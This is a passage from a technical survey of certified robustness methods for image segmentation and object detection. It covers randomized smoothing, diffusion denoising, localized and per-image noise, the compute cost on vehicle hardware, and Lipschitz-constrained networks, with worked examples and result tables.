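*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, a later paper by members of the same group, applies the threshold-and-abstain rule to attribution maps, which score how strongly each pixel influenced a classifier's decision. It marks the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, as important and the rest as unimportant. This turns the map into a two-class segmentation, and the method then uses SegCertify's theorem to certify each pixel's label or abstain.

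The experiments covered 12 attribution methods and five image classifiers, with 100 samples per image and a radius of 0.10. The methods that best combined stability and accuracy were RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and LRP, which traces the output back through the layers. Two gradient-based methods, applied to the last layer of one network, had high certification rates but located the relevant object no better than chance. The certificates established only that the output was stable, so an attribution, like a pixel label in a street scene, can be certified and still be wrong.

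In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to the search for the network components responsible for a particular behaviour. They repeat the search on random subsets of the example data and certify a component as included or excluded if the results agree often enough. Leaving out the unstable components gave circuits with up to 80% fewer components and often higher accuracy. Abstention is useful there because the circuit can do without an unstable component, whereas a vehicle still has to respond to whatever an unlabelled pixel shows.

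## Stronger segmentation certificates from denoisers and localized noise

The largest loss in certified segmentation comes from the base model's mistakes on noisy images, which coarser labels do not address. Some later methods try to reduce this loss directly. One removes the noise before segmentation, another adds less noise around the pixels it is labelling, and a third picks the noise level separately for each image. All three need more computation than SegCertify.

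### Matching the noise to a diffusion step

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, put a diffusion model in front of a segmentation network to remove the added noise. Their model works with 1,000 noise steps, each noisier than the one before. At step t, it expects an input of the form

√β_t · x + √(1 − β_t) · z,

where x is the clean image, z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and β_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. Randomized smoothing produces x + σz instead. Multiplying that by √β_t gives the image the right weight and leaves noise with standard deviation σ√β_t. The two forms agree when

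σ² = (1 − β_t) / β_t.

β_t has to be 0.94 for σ = 0.25 and 0.5 for σ = 1.0. The model reaches β_t = 0.5 at step 258. The denoiser then predicts the clean image in a single pass, the segmentation network labels the result, and SegCertify counts votes and runs its tests as before.

As with the simpler denoiser used for YOLOv3, the certificate remains valid because the denoiser counts as part of the base model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers. A poor denoiser can reduce the number of pixels that pass the test or cause more of those pixels to be mislabeled, but it cannot make a certificate false.

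A diffusion model normally generates an image by removing noise through every step. When Laousy and colleagues denoised that way, certified accuracy on Cityscapes fell from 77% to 70% at σ = 0.25 and from 47% to 29% at σ = 1.0. In one photograph, this erased a flower pot and a person reading, and changed the shape of the furniture. If a denoiser erased a pedestrian from most noisy copies of a street scene, SegCertify could certify the empty road as stable. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also uses many steps, but guides them and extends the certification analysis to the whole guided process.

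### Results against SegCertify

Laousy and colleagues tested both methods on the same 100 images per dataset, with 100 samples and τ = 0.75. Their best system combined the denoiser with a vision transformer trained only on clean images. A vision transformer is a network that can relate any part of an image to any other. Each cell gives certified accuracy, mean IoU and abstention.

| σ | Radius | Cityscapes, SegCertify | Cityscapes, denoiser | Pascal Context, SegCertify | Pascal Context, denoiser |
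|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 59% / 11% | 77% / 41% / 24% | 55% / 22% / 22% | 67% / 48% / 28% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% / 6% / 40% | 65% / 28% / 36% | 17% / 3% / 41% | 54% / 32% / 40% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 6% / 0% / 31% | 47% / 15% / 53% | 8% / 0% / 13% | 28% / 15% / 62% |

The paper's main result is a mean gain of 21 percentage points in accuracy and 14 in mean IoU across these six comparisons. Most of this gain comes from the two higher noise levels, where SegCertify used a network trained only for σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25 on Cityscapes, the denoiser scores 11 points lower than SegCertify in accuracy and 18 points lower in mean IoU.

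The table also leaves out Fischer and colleagues' half-scale result, which reaches 86% accuracy and 54% mean IoU at a radius of 0.34. The best denoiser result reaches 68% and 29%. Plain SegCertify therefore remains ahead on street scenes at both smaller radii. At 0.67 the denoiser does better, but more than half of the pixels have no label.

On Pascal Context, the denoiser approach outperforms SegCertify at every noise level, although at σ = 0.25 most of the gain comes from the segmentation network. With the denoiser and an HRNet trained on clean images, the best certified accuracy was 56% and mean IoU was 23%, almost the same as SegCertify's 55% and 22%. Switching to the transformer raised them to 67% and 48%. There, the denoiser mainly makes it possible to use a strong existing network without retraining it on noise.

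Results suffer more on street scenes because the denoiser accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels. A full Cityscapes image has 32 times as many pixels, so the method shrinks it by a factor of 8 in width and 4 in height, then enlarges the denoised result. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide is reduced to 2 pixels before denoising. At σ = 0.25, HRNet reached 58% accuracy on images enlarged to full scale, compared with 78% at quarter scale, where the image needs little enlarging.

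Shrinking the image can also average away some of the noise added beforehand. The published algorithm calculates the step from σ alone, so the step may be set for more noise than the denoiser receives.

### Does the denoiser suit the images?

The denoiser learned from ImageNet photographs, and medical images are a harder test of whether it works on other material. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the same pipeline to five datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They report a certified Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the sum of the two areas. The results for one X-ray dataset were:

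| Method | σ | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained network, no certificate | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Denoiser | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| SegCertify | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Denoiser | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The photograph-trained denoiser worked well on X-rays and outperformed denoisers that Laousy and colleagues trained on X-rays. As on Cityscapes, SegCertify was slightly better at the noise level its network had been trained for, but its performance collapsed at higher levels. The clavicles, the smallest structures tested, lost most of their score as the noise grew, and the band of abstained pixels around them widened. The closest equivalents in a street scene are poles and distant pedestrians, which a denoiser can erase even if it preserves the overall picture.

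### Why one attack cannot spend its budget twice

SegCertify is pessimistic in the same way as the box certificates for YOLOv3, because it assumes an attacker can use the full perturbation budget, the certified radius, against each pixel's label separately. If labels on the left depend mostly on the left half of the image, and labels on the right mostly on the right half, a real attacker has to divide the budget between the halves to change labels in both.

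With equal noise everywhere, each pixel's certificate depends only on the total size of the change, wherever in the image it falls. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) therefore vary the noise across the image. They divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels separately, with little noise in the cell itself and more in distant cells. The low noise nearby preserves the detail needed to label the cell, while the high noise far away makes its labels provably insensitive to changes there.

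If a label wins a share q of its noisy copies, it is safe from an image change δ as long as

Σ δ_d² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where δ_d is the change in pixel value d and σ_d is the noise level at that value. When all the noise levels are equal, this is the ordinary certified radius.

### A worked case with two regions

Split an image into a left and a right half. To label the left half, use σ = 0.25 on the left and σ = 1.0 on the right, and do the reverse for the right half. Suppose that every label wins 90% of its noisy copies, so that (Φ⁻¹(q))² is 1.64. Let a be the sum of squared changes in the left half and b the sum in the right half. The weights 1/σ² are 16 and 1, so an attack can threaten

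- the left labels only if 16a + b ≥ 1.64, and
- the right labels only if a + 16b ≥ 1.64.

The smallest attack on the left half sets b = 0 and needs a = 0.103, which is an l2 norm of 0.32. An attack that could change labels in both halves must meet both conditions. Adding them gives 17(a + b) ≥ 3.28, so the total squared change is at least 0.193, a norm of 0.44. Between 0.32 and 0.44, an attacker may be able to change labels in one half but not in both, so at least half of all labels stay the same. Uniform noise at σ = 0.25, with the same 90% agreement, gives no guarantee beyond 0.32.

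More regions increase the gain. If each of 24 cells depended only on itself, threatening all of them would take a perturbation with √24 (about 4.9) times the norm needed to threaten one. In practice, the extra noise in distant cells lowers the share of copies that agree, which offsets some of the gain.

### The linear program

For a real image, Schuchardt and colleagues let an optimizer search for the most damaging way to divide the budget. It chooses a squared change b_d for every part of the image and a marker t_n for every label, which is 1 if the label is certain to survive and 0 if it may change. The program minimizes the number of surviving labels, Σ t_n, subject to

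Σ_d w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ b_d ≥ (1 − t_n) η⁽ⁿ⁾ for every label n, and Σ_d b_d ≤ ε².

Here w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ is 1/σ_d² for the noise used on label n, η⁽ⁿ⁾ is (Φ⁻¹(q))² for that label, and ε is the size of the attack. The first condition lets the optimizer set a label's marker to 0 only when it has allocated enough perturbation to exceed that label's certificate. The minimum is a lower bound on how many labels stay unchanged under any single attack of size ε.

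A direct version for a half-size Cityscapes image would have about 2.1 million variables. Sharing noise levels within each of 24 grid cells and rounding each η down to one of 2,048 values per cell reduces that to about 49,000. The guarantee remains valid because rounding down can only weaken it.

The paper's results also use a relaxed program that is faster to solve. The usual relaxation lets t_n take any value between 0 and 1, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. The resulting guarantee can be much weaker. In the two-region case, at an attack size of 0.40, it covers only 17% of the labels instead of 50%.

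This collective certificate guarantees how many labels survive, but not which ones. A planner might know that at least 70% of the scene keeps its labels, but the attacker could choose the other 30%. The program can instead be restricted to the pixels of one pedestrian. But if those pixels all lie in one grid cell, they share the same noise, and an attack that threatens the most stable of them threatens them all. The attacker then doesn't have to divide its budget between cells, so the method helps least in determining whether the pedestrian's labels survive, which is what braking depends on most.

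### What 153,600 samples bought

Each grid cell needs its own noisy copies of the whole image. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, Schuchardt and colleagues used 15 cells with 10,240 samples each, which required 153,600 forward passes per image. The base model was U-Net, a convolutional network that combines features at several scales. The certificates held with 99% probability.

With 10,240 samples per pixel for both methods, localized smoothing gave a better combination of mean IoU and average certified radius wherever mean IoU was above 35.3%. In one comparison, it raised mean IoU from 46.3% to 52.4% and the average radius from 0.24 to 0.25. The linear program was essential because, for one choice of noise levels, the per-pixel certificates alone guaranteed no labels beyond a radius of 0.45, and adding the program extended the guarantee to 1.15 for some labels.

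In these comparisons, localized smoothing used 15 times as many forward passes as SegCertify. When SegCertify also received 153,600 samples, it outperformed localized smoothing at most settings. Localized smoothing kept its lead only for models with a mean IoU between 52.4% and 57.8%, or above 60.8%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* left localized smoothing out of its speed comparison because it uses so many samples.

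The results on Cityscapes were worse. Schuchardt and colleagues certified 50 scenes with DeepLabv3, using 24 cells. With 153,600 passes per scene for each method, localized smoothing beat SegCertify only where mean IoU was below 11%, which is about what a predictor that ignores the image can reach. With 153,600 samples per cell, or 3.7 million passes per scene, that limit rose only to 21%.

### Networks that look at the whole scene

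The Cityscapes result is the most direct test of the assumption that labels depend mainly on nearby pixels. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three explanations for it, which the experiment does not distinguish. The first is that DeepLabv3, which spaces out the inputs of its filters so that each label draws on a wide area, is less local than U-Net. The second is that, to save computation, they trained the Cityscapes networks on uniform noise instead of the localized noise used for certification. The third is that distance between grid cells may be a poor guide to which parts of a scene influence a label.

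The certificate is valid for any network, so a wrong assumption about locality only weakens it. To test the method on strongly local networks, Schuchardt and colleagues made U-Net process each quarter of the image separately. Localized smoothing then matched SegCertify's mean IoU and gave clearly larger average radii. Processing the quarters separately would be a serious drawback in driving, where the surrounding scene helps distinguish, say, a rider from a pedestrian.

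It is less certain that localized smoothing helps transformers. Schuchardt and colleagues note that transformers may learn to rely on a few parts of the input, which need not be close to the pixel being classified. Noise that grows with distance from that pixel would then hide the parts the network relies on. The best denoiser results above came from a transformer, so it is doubtful that the gains from denoising and localized noise would add up. A standard diffusion model is also designed for the same noise level across the whole image, while localized smoothing varies it.

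### Choosing the noise level for each image

While localized smoothing varies the noise within an image, other methods vary it between images, because some images stay recognizable under heavier noise than others. However, an attacker can then influence the noise level by changing the image. If the perturbed image gets a different noise level from the original, the two predictions come from different smoothed models, and the ordinary smoothing theorem does not relate them. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that this can undermine the guarantees of existing input-dependent methods.

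Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, prove that the certificate holds if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. They guarantee this by smoothing the choice as well:

1. A small network picks a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, by majority vote over noisy copies. The usual theorem gives a radius within which the pick cannot change.
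2. A classifier runs on fresh copies at the chosen level and gets its own certified radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two failure probabilities add up.

For example, if the choice is certified to 0.6 and the class to 0.8, the image gets a radius of 0.6. Some earlier methods kept the noise level constant by storing a region around each processed image, which made the answer for one image depend on the images before it. The smoothed choice does not require storing these regions and adds about 60% to the computation.

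On ImageNet, certified accuracy was:

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues' per-image system beat the previous best input-dependent method by a relative 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But at every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels did better, even though the per-image system used a classifier fine-tuned for the task. Its advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, it also beat every fixed level at radii of 1.75 and above. The system would help less in a vehicle that must meet a single radius, because the designers could pick the best fixed level for that radius.

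Sun and colleagues tested only image classification. The proof should carry over to segmentation if one noise level applies to the whole image, because SegCertify's certificates at that level would hold wherever the choice of level is certified. The framework also allows a different expert network for each noise level, which could avoid the collapse in SegCertify's performance when the noise exceeds what its network was trained for. But a single level per image would still be a compromise, because the wide roads in a street scene can be segmented under noise that is too heavy for distant pedestrians.

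## What thousands of forward passes cost on a moving vehicle

Randomized smoothing multiplies the base model's running time by the number of samples. This only slows down an experiment on a test set, but if a result arrives several seconds late on a moving vehicle, the vehicle has already passed the scene it describes.

### The time between two frames

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes the first standardized public benchmark for the computers that run neural networks in vehicles. Its synthetic driving scenes come at 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, but its fixed-rate tests run more slowly. The detection and segmentation networks each process 15 images a second, at 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, which leaves 67 milliseconds for each answer. A third network, which locates objects in 3D, receives images from six cameras 12 times a second, which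 leaves 83 milliseconds. The benchmark scores a computer by the time within which it returns 99.9% of its answers, because an occasional slow answer can be dangerous.

The first round of results, in July 2025, had nine submissions from two organizations. Only one ran at a fixed frame rate, and none came from a computer that met the safety requirements for production vehicles. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still listed this version as the latest in June 2026. That April, MLCommons (2026) added a modern detector, YOLOv11 Large, to a separate benchmark for devices outside data centres.

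Shojaei and colleagues give no latencies, but they considered 15 frames a second achievable on current commercial hardware, with one forward pass per frame. SegCertify needs at least 80 samples for an image of that size at its usual threshold of 0.75. At 15 forward passes a second, 80 samples would take 5.3 seconds.

The next table shows how many passes per second the published methods would need to process every frame. The segmentation figures are for full-size Cityscapes images. The minimum of 75 excludes the 10 extra samples that SegCertify's published settings use to guess each pixel's class.

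| Method | Passes per image | One camera, 30 frames a second | Six cameras, 12 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 30 | 72 |
| SegCertify, minimum at τ = 0.75 | 75 | 2,250 | 5,400 |
| SegCertify, τ = 0.75 as published | 110 | 3,300 | 7,920 |
| SegCertify, τ = 0.95 as published | 510 | 15,300 | 36,720 |
| Smoothed YOLOv3 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 144,000 |

Adding the noise also takes computation, separate from the forward passes. Each noisy copy of a colour Cityscapes image requires 6.3 million random numbers, so making 75 copies of each frame at 30 frames a second requires about 14 billion random numbers a second for one camera.

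### Measured times for segmentation

Fischer and colleagues timed SegCertify on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card from 2018, with 12 cores of a server processor. The results for Cityscapes at σ = 0.25 were:

| Scale | Samples | One pass, undefended network | SegCertify | Certified accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 100 | 0.38 s | 70 s | 84% | 43% |
| Half | 100 | 0.39 s | 76 s | 88% | 54% |
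| Full | 100 | 0.52 s | 93 s | 88% | 59% |
| Six scales, each also mirrored | 100 | 9.0 s | 1,041 s | 88% | 57% |
| Quarter | 500 | 0.38 s | 229 s | 83% | 42% |

In 93 seconds, a camera at 30 frames a second records nearly 2,800 more frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 kilometres. Averaging predictions over several scales, a common way to improve ordinary segmentation networks, made certification 11 times slower and did not raise certified accuracy. On the smaller images of Pascal Context, SegCertify took 14 to 19 seconds at a single scale. Localized smoothing, which draws separate noisy copies for every grid cell, took 1,204 seconds in Schuchardt and colleagues' work.

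SegCertify spends time on statistical tests as well as on running the network. Fischer and colleagues report that computing the p-values took about 30 seconds per image and the Holm correction 0.1 seconds. Most of those 30 seconds look avoidable. With 100 samples, a pixel's count can take only 101 values, so the program could compute just 101 p-values and look up the right one for each of the two million pixels. The lookup should take a small fraction of a second. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and nobody appears to have reported a timing.

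Excluding the time spent computing p-values, about 63 seconds remain at full scale, or 0.57 seconds for each of the 110 passes. The undefended network takes 0.52 seconds for one image, so processing several copies together seems to have saved no time. The undefended network takes only 0.14 seconds longer at full scale than at quarter scale, although it processes 16 times as many pixels. A straight line fitted to these two times implies that about 0.15 seconds of the full-scale pass scales with the number of pixels and the other 0.37 seconds is fixed.

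A likely cause of the fixed part is that every pass ends by enlarging the scores for all 19 classes to full size, which produces about 40 million numbers, although SegCertify needs only the winning class at each pixel. Fischer and colleagues say they did not optimize the program for speed, and they expect engineering to shorten its running time. Even without the fixed part, the 110 passes would take about 16 seconds on this card, or nearly 500 frames.

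### What faster hardware would change

For detection, Chiang and colleagues report that smoothing takes 2,000 times as much computation as running the ordinary detector, but they don't give a running time. Benchmarks of other detectors indicate how long 2,000 passes would take. NVIDIA measured two versions of SSD, a fast single-stage detector, on graphics cards of the same generation as the RTX 2080 Ti. The rates are for images processed in batches, which suits smoothing because all the noisy copies are available at once.

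| Detector | Graphics card | Images per second | Time for 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with ResNet-34 | 70 W | 137 | 14.6 s |
| SSD with ResNet-34 | 280 W | 415 | 4.8 s |
| SSD with MobileNet | 70 W | 7,609 | 0.26 s |
| SSD with MobileNet | 280 W | 22,945 | 0.09 s |

Smoothing the larger detector at 30 frames a second would take 145 of the 280-watt cards for each camera, drawing about 40 kilowatts. Computer chips in vehicles use tens to hundreds of watts, according to Shojaei and colleagues. The MobileNet version comes close to the frame rate because it is a far smaller network. It would probably be poor at finding distant pedestrians, and its outputs might vary too much under noise to give useful certificates. Shojaei and colleagues chose 8-megapixel images for their benchmark partly because high resolution helps with small and distant objects.

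Detection takes more computation in crowded scenes because non-maximum suppression has more candidate boxes to filter. A smoothed detector repeats that step on every noisy copy of the image.

Chips designed for vehicles are not necessarily faster than these cards. Gwennap, in *Nvidia Orin Appears in MLPerf*, reports that Orin, an Nvidia processor for vehicles and other devices, classified 6,139 images a second with ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Using the same network, NVIDIA measured 5,622 images a second on the 70-watt card and 16,563 on the 280-watt card. The benchmark images are 224 × 224, and a full Cityscapes image has 42 times as many pixels. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, Orin could run the same network on about 147 full-size images a second, and 75 samples would take about half a second, or 15 frames. A segmentation network would take longer because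 it also has to compute a label for every pixel.

NVIDIA rates Orin, introduced in 2021, at 254 trillion operations a second, and its 2024 successor Thor at up to 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If speed rose in the same proportion, 75 samples would take 0.13 seconds, or about four frames. So a vehicle chip could run certified segmentation for a single camera at the minimum sample count, under optimistic assumptions and with nothing else running. But at that minimum, a pixel gets a label only if all 75 samples agree. Detection with 2,000 samples is still far too slow for any detector that needs high resolution.

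Denoising adds a second network to every pass, and diffusion models require a lot of computation. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, Stable Diffusion XL takes 12.9 seconds to generate one image, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks*. The denoiser that Laousy and colleagues put in front of SegCertify is a different model and runs for only one step, so it would take much less time per image. However, it would have to process every noisy copy.

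### Why offline certificates do not remove the cost

A certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a vehicle has to compute that model's output to benefit from the guarantee, which means running the base model on many noisy copies of each frame. Certifying recorded images in a data centre and then running the base model once per frame on the road is not enough. Suppose SegCertify proves that the smoothed model labels the pixels of a recorded pedestrian "person" under any change of norm up to 0.17. The base model could still label the same pixels "road", even on the unaltered image.

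Computing an output can take far fewer samples than certifying it, as Cohen and colleagues' faster procedure for classifiers showed.

This saving is smaller for segmentation. Fischer and colleagues use one procedure for both purposes, because checking a pixel against the threshold also gives its certificate. They suggest using fewer samples and a larger failure probability when speed matters. Another option is to lower the threshold to 0.5 in the vehicle and test only whether a majority of the noisy copies agree. With the Bonferroni correction and α = 0.001, a full-size Cityscapes image then needs at least 31 samples instead of 75. With 100 samples, 81 must agree on a pixel instead of 98.

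A label obtained this way has no certified radius of its own. But if a pixel's class would have passed the 0.75 threshold on the unaltered frame, the theorem guarantees that the class keeps its majority under any attack of norm below 0.17, so apart from sampling errors the vehicle gets either the same label or none. The vehicle cannot check this condition because it has only the frame that the attacker may have altered, but offline certification can estimate how often the condition holds on recorded drives. Even 31 samples per frame require 930 passes a second for each camera at 30 frames a second.

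For detection, Chiang and colleagues give separate procedures for prediction and certification. Both draw noisy copies and sort the coordinates, but prediction uses only the median, which needs fewer samples than the certified limits near the ends of the sorted list. If a box edge has a standard deviation of 5 pixels under noise, the median of 100 samples typically differs from the exact median by 0.6 pixels, compared with 0.14 for 2,000 samples. Position errors this small would rarely matter to a vehicle, but missing boxes matter more. An object that the base model finds in 60% of the noisy copies should always appear in the smoothed output, but with 100 samples it would drop out of about 2% of frames by chance.

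### Drawing fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples per image. Seferis and colleagues found that a classifier can lose as little as a fifth of its certified radius when the sample count falls by a factor of 10 to 100. This result doesn't carry over directly to detection and segmentation, where the user fixes the radius in advance and fewer samples instead lead to more abstentions or wider intervals.

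At the 148-sample minimum for smoothed YOLOv3, the bounds on each box edge are the smallest and largest sampled values, so an object loses its certificate if the detector misses it in even one noisy copy. With 500 samples, up to 14 copies (2.8%) can give outlying values on each side without removing the certificate, and with 2,000, about 5% can. Small and distant objects are the most likely to disappear under noise, so they would probably lose their certificates first.

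Other methods adjust the number of samples to the image. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, start with a small batch and draw a larger one only if the first doesn't prove the required radius. The allowed failure probability must be divided among the tests, because each one is another chance to certify a radius wrongly by luck. They report needing up to 55 times fewer samples for image classifiers, but the user learns only that the image meets the chosen radius, not how far the true radius extends beyond it.

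SegCertify also fixes its radius in advance, so early stopping suits it well in principle. Dividing α equally between two tests raises the minimum sample count at τ = 0.75 from 75 to only 78. However, each forward pass labels the whole image. Sky pixels may pass the test after 78 samples while a cyclist's outline needs 500, and the network has to process the sky again in every additional noisy copy. Early stopping therefore saves time only if the vehicle can do without labels for the pixels still undecided, which are mostly at object boundaries.

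*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) chooses the sample size from a first estimate of how stable the image is, and uses fewer samples where extra ones would add little to the radius. On image classifiers, this made certification more than three times faster but reduced the radius by up to 0.05. That reduction would be large compared with SegCertify's usual radius of 0.17. Since SegCertify's radius is fixed, an equivalent rule would have to limit the number of pixels that lose their labels instead.

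Both adaptive methods reduce the average amount of computation, but designers have to plan for the slowest frames. Predictions are less stable under noise in fog or in scenes with many small objects, so those frames would need the full number of samples. Designers could set a time limit and let the model abstain when it runs out, but it would then abstain mostly in difficult scenes.

Neither these methods nor Lin and colleagues' Laplace-based reformulation appears to have been tested on detection or segmentation. Multiplying the published factors together would overstate the total reduction in samples, because several of the methods eliminate the same ones.

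### Making each pass cheaper

The noisy copies do not depend on one another, so a processor can run them in batches. Batching lets many images use the network's weights each time they are loaded, but each image still needs its own calculations and memory. Fischer and colleagues could fit only 4 copies in a batch at full scale, compared with 24 at quarter scale. Splitting the copies across several processors could shorten the wait almost in proportion to the number of processors, but it would not reduce the energy used for each frame.

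Low-precision arithmetic reduces the work in each pass. The optimized submissions to the automotive benchmark used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any base model. Even the noisy image can be rounded to whole pixel values, as long as the rounding happens after the noise is added, because it then counts as part of the base model. However, the vehicle must run the same low-precision network that the engineers certified, since a change in rounding can alter some of the votes.

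Shojaei and colleagues require low-precision versions of the detection and segmentation networks to keep 99.9% of the original accuracy on ordinary driving images. A network could meet that requirement and still be less consistent than the original on noisy copies, which would increase abstention, so engineers would have to measure consistency separately.

Processing smaller images is another option. In Fischer and colleagues' segmentation results, going from full to quarter scale reduced the pixels processed by a factor of 16, but certification time fell by only a quarter, and mean IoU dropped from 59% to 43%. An optimized program that does not enlarge all the class scores after every pass should save more time, but the loss of detail would remain.

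### Selected frames and offline audits

A vehicle could smooth only some of its frames. Certifying one frame a second with SegCertify's 110 passes adds less than four times the ordinary network's load for one camera. On the Orin estimate above, those passes would take about 0.75 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 10 metres. The car would travel 14 metres between certified frames.

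This is too slow for emergency braking. It could run as a background check, with the vehicle comparing the certified labels to the ordinary network's output for the same frame and slowing down if they disagree about an obstacle. But frames between these checks have no guarantee, and an attacker could alter only those frames. The vehicle also cannot take one sample from each of 75 successive frames and pool the votes, because the theorem requires all the samples to be noisy copies of one image.

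An offline audit has no deadline, so it can use thousands of samples and several noise levels. At 93 seconds per image, certifying an hour of video from one camera, or 108,000 frames, would take 116 days on one RTX 2080 Ti. Certifying one frame per second of video would take just under four days. The work divides easily among many machines.

Engineers would have to repeat the audit whenever they changed the network. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed when the new network is a slightly altered version of the old one, for instance after conversion to low precision. The method estimates the share of noisy copies on which the two networks disagree and subtracts it from the old bound, instead of estimating the new network's vote from scratch.

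When two networks rarely disagree, it takes few samples to bound how often they do. Suppose the old network had a lower bound of 90% on its top class, and the two networks agree on all 1,000 new samples. With α = 0.001, the disagreement rate is then below 0.7%, so the new network's bound is 89.3%, and its radius at σ = 0.25 falls only from 0.32 to 0.31. The failure probabilities of the two estimates add up. The reported speed-ups, again for image classifiers, are a few-fold at best. The method can shorten a repeated audit of recorded images, but it cannot help with a new frame on the road, which has no earlier certificate to reuse.

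## Rival guarantees on the same tasks

Smoothing needs many passes through the base model because it relies only on the model's outputs. Engineers can avoid most of that computation by building a network whose sensitivity to its input is known in advance, or by keeping an ordinary network and accepting a guarantee about random image changes instead of all changes. Deterministic verification works on ordinary networks and covers every change within a set, but so far only for small detectors.

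### A network with a built-in limit

A function is L-Lipschitz if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a segmentation network with this property, based on the convolutional network DeepLabV3. Finding the smallest valid L, called the Lipschitz constant, is computationally intractable for an existing network, so they constrained each layer during training so that it cannot amplify a change. The product of the layers' constants is then a usable upper bound on the whole network's constant. They excluded transformers because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz-continuous.

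The network gives every pixel a score for each class. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. For changes measured in the l2 norm, the pixel's label cannot change within a radius of

R = margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the smallest output change that closes the gap, measured in l2 norm, lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the other half. This change has a norm of margin/√2, and an attacker must change the image by at least 1/L times that amount to produce it. With L = 1, a pixel needs a margin of 0.24 for a radius of 0.17.

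One forward pass gives both the labels and the margins. The guarantee has no failure probability, and it applies to the network the vehicle would run.

### Sorting the pixels by cost

The Lipschitz limit applies to the scores of all pixels together, so an attacker who wants to change several labels has to divide a single budget among them. For an attack of size ε, the total budget is ε², and changing a pixel with radius R uses up R² of it. The attacker does the most damage by starting with the pixels that have the smallest radii. Massena and colleagues therefore sort the pixels by radius and add up the squared radii from the smallest, stopping before the sum exceeds ε². Pixels that the network already gets wrong add zero to the sum. The share of pixels left over is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

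Suppose an image has five pixels, one already misclassified and the others with radii of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.16. An attack of size 0.17 could change any one of the four correct pixels, but it can change several together only if their squared radii sum to at most 0.17², or 0.0289. The two smallest squared radii sum to 0.0244, and adding a third exceeds the limit. The attack can therefore change at most two correct pixels, so the certified accuracy is two out of five, or 40%.

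The shared budget matters a lot on a large image. If every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image had a radius of 0.001, an attack of size 0.17 could change the labels of at most 28,900 pixels, or 2.8%, but the attacker could choose which ones. Changing the labels of all 5,000 pixels of a pedestrian would need an attack of only about 0.07.

The published results for people show this weakness. On Cityscapes, the guaranteed IoU for the class "person" was 47% with no attack, 32% at a radius of 0.01, 11% at 0.05 and 4% at 0.10. At 0.10, the guaranteed accuracy over all pixels was still 82%. In a test on images of the intestine, the certificate at a radius of 0.10 did not rule out an attack that erased up to 61% of a polyp's pixels. These bounds are pessimistic because the calculation assumes that an attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size.

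The true labels are unknown while driving, so Massena and colleagues apply the same sorting to the labels the network predicts for the clean image. They can also restrict the sorting to one group of pixels to calculate how large an attack would have to be to change the labels of, say, 90% of a detected object's pixels.

### The comparison on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify running on an ordinary DeepLabV3 they had trained on noisy images. They counted abstentions as errors.

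| Radius | Method | Noise level σ | Passes | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | none | 1 | 81.80% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 0.3 | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 0.2 | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | none | 1 | 77.34% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.4 | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.2 | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

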